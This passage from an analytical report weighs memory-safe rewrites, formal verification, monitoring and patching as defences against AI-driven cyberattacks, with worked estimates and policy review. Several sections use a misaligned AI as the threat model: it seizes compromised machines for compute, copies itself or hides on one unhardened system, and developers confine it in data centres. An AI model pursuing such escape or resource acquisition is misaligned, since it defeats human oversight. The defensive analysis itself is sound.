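n ≈ n₁·n₂ / m.

For example, if two teams each find 100 flaws and 20 of them were found by both teams, there are about 500 flaws in total, and the teams have found 180. If both teams found only one of the same flaws, there are about 10,000. The member of the kernel security team wrote that duplicate reports, which never used to occur, now arrived every day. He suspected that people were reporting flaws faster than developers were adding them, so the backlog might be shrinking, though he expected a few chaotic years first.

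The estimate is too low if both teams use similar AI models, because they will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones. This overlap helps defenders, though. In Anderson's model, the defender usually missed the bug the attacker found because different testers find different bugs. If the attacker uses an AI model like the defender's, the defender is more likely to have fixed that bug already. Defenders would lose this advantage against a misaligned AI with abilities that none of their models share.

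Finally, the argument assumes that every fix reaches every machine. On a computer that never receives updates, the defender's discoveries don't help, and the number of usable flaws is n·f. This number only rises as the search improves, from 1 to 99. Haigh advises organisations to replace internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, or to take them offline. Until then, he says, their owners should assume that an attacker may already be inside.

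## Which would relieve defenders sooner, safer code or more monitoring?

Safer code does little for the machines in Haigh's warning, because a device that takes no updates cannot receive a rewritten program either. For other machines, defenders have to decide whether to pay for safer code or more monitoring first. Some engineers want to replace vulnerable code, because monitoring and patching never end. Sceptics answer that nobody could replace enough of it before a capable AI attacker arrived.

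### The case for rebuilding

The most detailed plan, Bradley and Sastry's *The Great Refactor* (August 2025), proposes a non-profit organisation that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of C and C++ in open-source libraries into Rust before 2030, for about $100 million. It argues that the obstacle has been labour, because engineers know how to get rid of memory errors but many libraries that thousands of companies depend on have only a few volunteer maintainers. A company that paid for a rewrite would bear the whole cost while everyone shared the benefit. Bradley and Sastry therefore want public funding, with industry contributing 30% to 40% of the total.

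CISA also points out that scanning for vulnerabilities and developing new defences take work every year, while code in a memory-safe language stays memory-safe without further effort. The exception is unsafe blocks, where someone still has to review every change.

The proposal allows $220,000 a year for a security engineer, plus 40% for benefits and taxes, so its whole budget would employ roughly 64 engineers for five years. They might protect a few large companies if they worked in monitoring, while the same money spent on rewriting shared libraries would protect every organisation that installed them.

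Justin Cappos and Evan Johnson, two computer scientists at New York University, published a broader argument in April 2026. Its premise, according to NYU Tandon's *With $1 Cyberattacks on the Rise, Durable Defenses Pay Off*, is that an AI-powered attack can now cost less than a dollar. At that price, many machines no longer pass Gaynor's test of whether breaking in costs more than the assets are worth. According to NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Caution* (2026), Cappos and Johnson recommend memory-safe languages where possible, sandboxes and formal verification. They consider AI bug-finders useful but think these tools treat "the symptom, not the cause". They concede that nobody yet knows whether the tools will favour attackers or defenders.

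Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues more firmly that patching will fail. With AI's help, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. This alarms Galois because attackers can use similar models and need only one bug that Mozilla has missed. Galois calls a proof of correctness "the last patch you need" and wants developers to produce one for each critical component, such as those that isolate memory or control access.

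Galois sells verification, but its evidence supports patching at least as well. Attackers can no longer use those 423 bugs on an up-to-date browser. A product with verified parts can also still need patches, as the bugs in the unverified parts of lean-zip showed. Joshua Saxe, who led a team at Meta that tested the hacking abilities of AI models, told ChinaTalk that AI has so far favoured defenders, partly through mass bug-fixing. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) predicts enormous benefits from models that find and fix flaws, but also more volatility, because the same knowledge helps attackers. The case for rebuilding is therefore that patching, though useful, is a permanent and uneven effort.

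### Checking the Great Refactor's numbers

The proposal pays for 15 Rust engineers to validate the translations. With 225 working days a year, they would have 16,875 working days between them over five years. Each would have to validate

100,000,000 / 16,875 ≈ 5,900 lines a day,

or about 12 lines a minute. A project that started in January 2027 would have only three years left before 2030, and the figure would rise to nearly 10,000 lines a day. Nobody can read unfamiliar code carefully at that speed. If an engineer could properly review 500 lines a day, which is a guess, the 15 would get through about 8% of the code in five years. Reviewing all of it would take about 180 engineers and cost around $250 million.

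Bradley and Sastry want automated checks to compare each translation with the original and experts to provide a final layer of review, rather than having people read everything first. The Rust compiler also checks all safe Rust code for memory safety. In Intel's experiment with libgit2, one developer got a 112,000-line translation working in eight hours. At that rate, repairing 100 million lines would take only about four of the 75 engineer-years available. But the libgit2 translation had passed only a few checks by then, and a library that handles logins or encryption needs many more. The staff budget looks large enough to get the code running, but much too small to establish that all of it is correct.

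The AI budget is $1 million a year, or five cents a line. The reported costs of other translations give some idea of whether that is enough.

| Basis | Cost per line | Cost for 100 million lines |
|---|---|---|
| Great Refactor's AI budget | 5 cents | $5 million |
| IDEAS on libgit2, before repairs | 2.3 cents | $2.3 million |
| Reboot on six interpreters | About 8 cents | About $8 million |
| Bun | 31 cents | $31 million |

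The figure for Reboot assumes that its shortest program was the cheapest to translate and its longest the most expensive. At Bun's price, the total budget would rise from $98 million to about $124 million. The increase is manageable, and AI services may become cheaper. But Root.cz's *JavaScriptový runtime Bun byl přepsán ze Zigu do Rustu za 11 dní* reports that Bun's Rust deliberately resembles the original Zig, to make it easier to check. Bradley and Sastry want clean, well-documented Rust that maintainers will enjoy working on, which could cost more.

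They expect the project to save about $2 billion. They assume that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000, that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, that an exploited one costs $4.8 million, and that 70% are memory errors. The proposal doesn't state how many vulnerabilities the code contains, but the result fits about 1,000 per million lines:

- 100 million lines would contain 100,000 vulnerabilities, of which 70,000 would be memory errors.
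- Fixing those one by one would cost $210 million.
- Attackers would exploit 350 of them, at a cost of $1.68 billion.

The total saving is $1.89 billion. A density of 1,000 memory errors per million lines is close to Vander Stoep's figure for Android's C and C++ code. But that figure includes errors found over many years, and a rewrite saves nothing on those that developers have already fixed. If only a tenth remain, the saving falls to $189 million. If only half of the users then install the new libraries, it falls to about $95 million, roughly the cost of the project.

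The estimate could also be too low, because attackers may use one flaw against thousands of victims. Heartbleed, a memory error in OpenSSL that became public in 2014, let outsiders read passwords and keys from the memory of at least half a million servers. Bradley and Sastry cite an estimate that replacing the exposed keys and cleaning up cost at least $500 million. Preventing one more flaw that costly would save five times what the project costs, so the investment seems sensible even though the $2 billion figure is uncertain.

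daily.dev, which summarises an IEEE Spectrum article on the Great Refactor, lists finding the $100 million among the remaining challenges. No funder appears to have announced support on that scale. Much smaller projects have gone ahead. Barrett-Wilt (2025), in *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*, reports a $5 million award from DARPA to four universities for research on translating C to Rust. According to Slashdot's *Canonical is Funding a PhD to Automate C to Rust Translation* (2026), the company behind Ubuntu Linux is paying for a three-year doctoral project, and UK Research and Innovation is matching the money. These projects may improve the tools, but they don't pay anyone to get 100 million lines into use.

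### A proved core with sandboxed edges

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests in *A shallow dive into formal verification* (2026) that most code does not need to be safe. He expects software to split into a secure core and many insecure programs at the edges. Each edge program would run in a sandbox with only the permissions it needs. Developers would keep the core as small as possible and use AI to prove it correct. His candidates for the core include part of the operating system's kernel, Ethereum itself and eventually some hardware.

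Buterin thinks verification works best where the goal is much simpler than the program that achieves it. His example is a cryptographic proof system whose code is very complex but whose main security requirement fits in a sentence. A word processor, by contrast, belongs at the edge, because a complete description of what it should do would be very long.

A variation on the earlier model of breaches shows what the core could contribute. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of taking over an edge program on a given system, and then a 50% chance of breaking out of its sandbox. The chance of taking over the system is

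0.02 × 0.5 = 1%.

If a proved core reduces the chance of breaking out to 0.5%, the overall chance falls to 0.01%, even if the edge program is not rewritten. Among 10,000 systems with monitoring that stops nine in ten intrusions, the expected number of undetected breaches falls a hundredfold, from 10 to 0.1.

A secure sandbox only helps if the attacker needs to leave it. An attacker who controls a sandboxed database already has the customer records stored inside. A misaligned AI that wants computing power could use whatever processor time and network access a compromised edge program has. Permissions limit both kinds of damage, but somebody has to set them correctly for each program.

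The core may have gaps too. Buterin describes a bug in libcrux, a cryptographic library with verified parts. The library produced different keys and signatures from the same input on different kinds of computer, because the code for one type of processor had no complete proof. Since no specification captures everything people intend, he recommends stating an intention in several ways and having a computer check that they agree.

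Buterin regards AI bug-finding as a severe but temporary problem for defenders. His plan relies less on replacing huge amounts of code than the Great Refactor does, and projects such as the Nitro Isolation Engine show that companies can build the cores it needs. Moving existing applications into tight sandboxes without breaking them is harder.

### What if only some systems are safer?

Sceptics grant that engineers can make particular programs very hard to break into, but argue that a capable AI on the internet can choose among millions of targets and will attack those that nobody has hardened. On this view, defenders gain little until they have rebuilt almost everything, and they have to finish before such an AI attacks.

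The model of breaches supports part of this argument. If each of 10,000 systems has a 1% chance of being exploited and monitoring stops nine in ten intrusions, defenders can expect ten undetected breaches. The table shows what happens if some systems become completely immune and the others stay the same.

| Systems made immune | Expected undetected breaches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
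| None | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 5 | 99% |
| 90% | 1 | 63% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 1% |

Hardening 90% of the systems prevents nine breaches out of ten, but the attacker still has a 63% chance of getting in somewhere. Whether that is good enough depends on what the attacker wants. An AI system that needs thousands of machines to run copies of itself would lose most of them, but one that needs only a single place to hide would probably still find it.

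The result could also be worse than the table suggests, because an attacker can redirect its effort. If it stops attacking the immune systems and makes ten times as many independent attempts on the remaining 1,000, the chance of exploiting each of those rises from 1% to nearly 10%, and the expected number of breaches returns to almost ten. This is an extreme case, since repeated searches of the same code find fewer and fewer new flaws, but it shows that cutting targets by 90% may reduce breaches by much less.

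If 9,000 systems no longer need close attention, the monitoring team can also concentrate on the other 1,000. If it then stops 99% of intrusions there instead of 90%, the expected number of breaches falls to 0.1, the same as if defenders had made 99% of all systems immune. Together, safer code and monitoring therefore prevent more breaches than the table shows, provided the team knows which systems remain weak.

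No measure available today makes a system immune, because stolen passwords and logic errors remain. The proportions in the table are useful for thinking about coverage, but they don't predict what a switch to Rust would achieve.

The usual reply to the sceptics is defence in depth, which puts several barriers between an entry point and anything valuable. An attacker who takes over a forgotten server must still get past login checks, network rules and the protections on other machines. Most of these barriers work by delaying the attacker, so they protect less against a fast one. If a human team needs a week to plan for each of four barriers, the attack takes four weeks, and Mandiant's median detection time of 14 days is soon enough to catch it. An AI system that needs an hour for each barrier would finish in four hours, long before the 14 days are up.

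Other barriers are each meant to stop an attacker completely, so that one still holds if another fails. If two of them each fail 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail only once in 10,000 attempts. But if the same kernel enforces both, a single kernel flaw defeats both, and the second barrier adds almost no protection.

This dependence on the kernel is also a reason for optimism about safer code, because a much more secure kernel strengthens every barrier that relies on it. Defenders cannot harden every program before a capable AI attacker arrives, but they might harden the few components their other defences depend on.

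### Start with the code that many systems share

If a kernel and libraries shared by all 10,000 systems in the earlier example account for 0.6 percentage points of each system's 1% risk, one successful rewrite of that code would reduce the expected number of undetected breaches from ten to four. The other 0.4 points come from software that is different on every system, so rewriting it would take 10,000 separate projects and still leave six. These proportions are made up, but rewriting shared code once does take less work than rewriting different software for every system. Hardening shared code also removes the flaws that could expose every system at once.

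Bradley and Sastry give examples of how few people maintain such code. Dnsmasq, which helps computers find addresses on a network, had one main maintainer when researchers found several buffer overflows in it in 2017. Most versions of Linux, many home routers and Android devices included it.

Another of their examples is mistaken. They describe a 2019 flaw in Exim, mail software then installed on 57% of public email servers, as a heap overflow. But the flaw whose number they cite let attackers run commands on the server without corrupting memory, so a faithful translation of Exim into Rust would have preserved it.

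They suggest beginning with file parsers, network protocols and system utilities. An ideal library to translate first would have many users, few maintainers, and enough tests to show whether the translation is correct. Libraries with few maintainers seldom have enough tests, since volunteers with little time rarely write thorough ones. AI-written tests may help, as in Arvinte and Cornelius's experiment, but the libraries that most need translating are likely to be among the harder ones to translate safely.

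Developers can also prove that important parts of shared code are correct. Runtime Verification's *Correctness Is Not Optional* announces a proof about the routine that unpacks incoming data in Android's Binder, which the company says runs on three billion devices. The proof concerns the Rust version, so it doesn't apply to phones that still use the C version. But because the routine is so widely used, one proof about it can benefit more people than securing thousands of separate applications.

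Translating a popular library from C could also add a logic error, which an attacker could exploit wherever the library is used. Developers can reduce this risk by releasing the new version to a small share of users first and keeping the C version available in case they need to go back.

### Writing the code is only the first delay

Porting a program in days leaves much less time for the old and new versions to drift apart. During a longer rewrite, colleagues keep adding functions to the old version, and the new one has to catch up. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how this can stretch a nine-month plan to 18 months or more. Bun's developer had estimated that a small team would need a full year for the rewrite, during which users would see no improvements.

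The maintainers then have to accept the new code. Some may not know Rust, and others may not want to maintain a large program they did not write. Bradley and Sastry set aside $2 million a year for grants to maintainers and pay five people to help with adoption. But their organisation would exist for only three to five years, and its libraries would need maintenance for much longer. Rust itself has a similar problem. Beránek (2026), in *How to fund Rust contributors*, writes that volunteers do a large part of the work on the language, that some burn out, and that only a fraction of contributors receive funding.

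Next, other companies have to build the new library into their products and deliver them to users. Google's Rust version of giflib protected Google's servers while three released versions of Debian still contained a vulnerable C version. Makers of aircraft or medical devices may also need to show regulators that a changed component is safe, which discourages them from replacing one that works. Bradley and Sastry acknowledge that operators of critical infrastructure often keep old software because they fear disrupting a stable system.

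A simple formula separates these delays. Let w be the time needed to write, test and approve the new code, and τ the average time a machine then waits before receiving it. If machines receive it at a constant rate, the share that runs it t years after the project starts is

share = 1 − e^(−(t−w)/τ), for t greater than w.

The waiting times in this table are assumptions. The table compares a version that takes a year to prepare with one that takes a month.

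| Machine | Average wait (τ) | After 3 years, one-year preparation | After 3 years, one-month preparation | After 10 years, one-year preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone with automatic updates | 3 months | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Home router | 5 years | 33% | 44% | 83% |
| Industrial controller | 20 years | 10% | 14% | 36% |

Preparing the code 12 times as fast raises the share of controllers protected after three years by only four percentage points. For such equipment, a reliable way to install updates would help far more than a better translation model. Slow installation delays patches too, so better update systems are worth having whichever approach defenders prefer.

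The organisations with the longest delays are often those with the weakest monitoring. Murphy and Stone accept that AI might let some well-equipped companies verify all their software, but they think this has little relevance to most companies.

### What governments and Microsoft have committed to

In January 2025, the US agencies CISA and the FBI advised makers of software for critical infrastructure to publish a memory-safety roadmap by 1 January 2026, unless support for the product ends before 2030. A roadmap is a dated plan for moving to memory-safe languages, and it should prioritise the most exposed code, such as code that handles network traffic or encryption. The advice is voluntary, and a company can meet it with a plan that takes many years. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, which also publishes guidance on these roadmaps, expects the move to memory-safe languages to reduce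 what manufacturers and their customers spend on memory errors.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding but does not prescribe a programming language. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers, from 11 December 2027, to design connected products to limit their attack surface and to sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must also provide security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting starts earlier, on 11 September 2026.

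A manufacturer could meet these requirements with a program written in C, provided it knew of no exploitable flaw in the program. The Act may therefore encourage patching more than the use of safe languages. Its main design rules also don't apply to products sold before the 2027 date unless the manufacturer later makes substantial changes to those products. A factory controller bought in 2026 may stay in use for 20 years without ever being subject to the rules.

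Microsoft briefly seemed to have set a much bolder goal. CNews' *Создатель Linux Ubuntu подарит миру переводчик с самого главного языка программирования* (2026) reports that Galen Hunt, a senior engineer there, announced in December 2025 that he wanted to replace the company's C and C++ by 2030. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* quotes the target in his job advertisement: "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". That is about 50,000 lines per working day, eight times the rate the Great Refactor would need. The article praises the ambition but calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers could modernise millions of lines within months.

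Hunt soon clarified that his team was researching tools for moving code between languages. He added that Microsoft was not using AI to rewrite Windows in Rust, and that he had not meant to announce a new strategy. His original post is therefore no evidence that Microsoft, one of the largest owners of C and C++ code, will have replaced that code by 2030.

### One, three and ten years

This comparison of the three approaches over time combines measured results with guesses about adoption and future AI systems. In the table, the last column and everything about the tenth year are judgements.

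| Time | Safer code | Monitoring | Patching | Most relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | Hardened libraries, a few rewritten parsers, verified isolation at some cloud providers | Wider coverage and faster triage | Hundreds of fixes in well-staffed projects | Patching and monitoring |
| Three years | Far fewer memory errors in products that change quickly and update automatically | Limited by slow responses and devices without sensors | Depends on whether maintainers can keep up | Safer code for browsers, phones and clouds, monitoring elsewhere |
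| Ten years | In most phones and servers, many routers and some industrial equipment | Still necessary for stolen credentials and logic errors | Fewer urgent fixes | Safer code |

Within a year, an organisation can extend its monitoring, install patches faster, close services and turn on a hardened C++ library, all without waiting for anyone to rewrite its software. Most of its C code will still be there. If a capable misaligned AI appeared in that time, safer code would have reached too few machines to greatly reduce what defenders must cover.

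By the third year, the difference between products matters more. If developers stopped adding memory errors today and existing ones disappeared at past rates, Chromium would still have about 24% of its current errors after three years and about 1% after ten, while OpenSSL would have about 66% and 24%. To improve as quickly as Chromium, a project such as OpenSSL needs a rewrite or hardware protection. Chrome users would also receive the improved code almost immediately, whereas routers that contain OpenSSL need their owners to install the update.

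Safer code would probably relieve patching teams sooner than monitoring teams. Memory errors make up 31% of the classified flaws in CISA's catalogue, so an organisation whose software had none might face roughly a third fewer emergency patches. The number of false alerts would hardly change, because harmless events cause them. In the earlier example, 1,000 of the day's 1,010 alerts were false, and perfect code would remove at most the other ten. Analysts would gain time only if the organisation could safely watch some systems less closely.

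AI progress could shift these judgements in either direction. If models learn to translate and verify large libraries reliably, useful rewrites could arrive in the first year, although installation would still delay their effect. If attackers learn to find old memory errors much faster than defenders can fix them, waiting three years for safer code becomes more dangerous, and closing or isolating exposed services becomes more urgent. Better AI triage would help monitoring most if defenders also trusted software to disconnect machines without human approval.

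Safer code could bring relief sooner in AI developers' own data centres than across the internet. One company controls all the systems that confine an AI there, so it can choose the hardware, replace the hypervisor and install updates everywhere without persuading thousands of other organisations. Amazon already offers a partly verified isolation engine on some of its computers, so a determined developer might deploy something similar within a year or two. The developer would still need to monitor how the AI uses its permissions.
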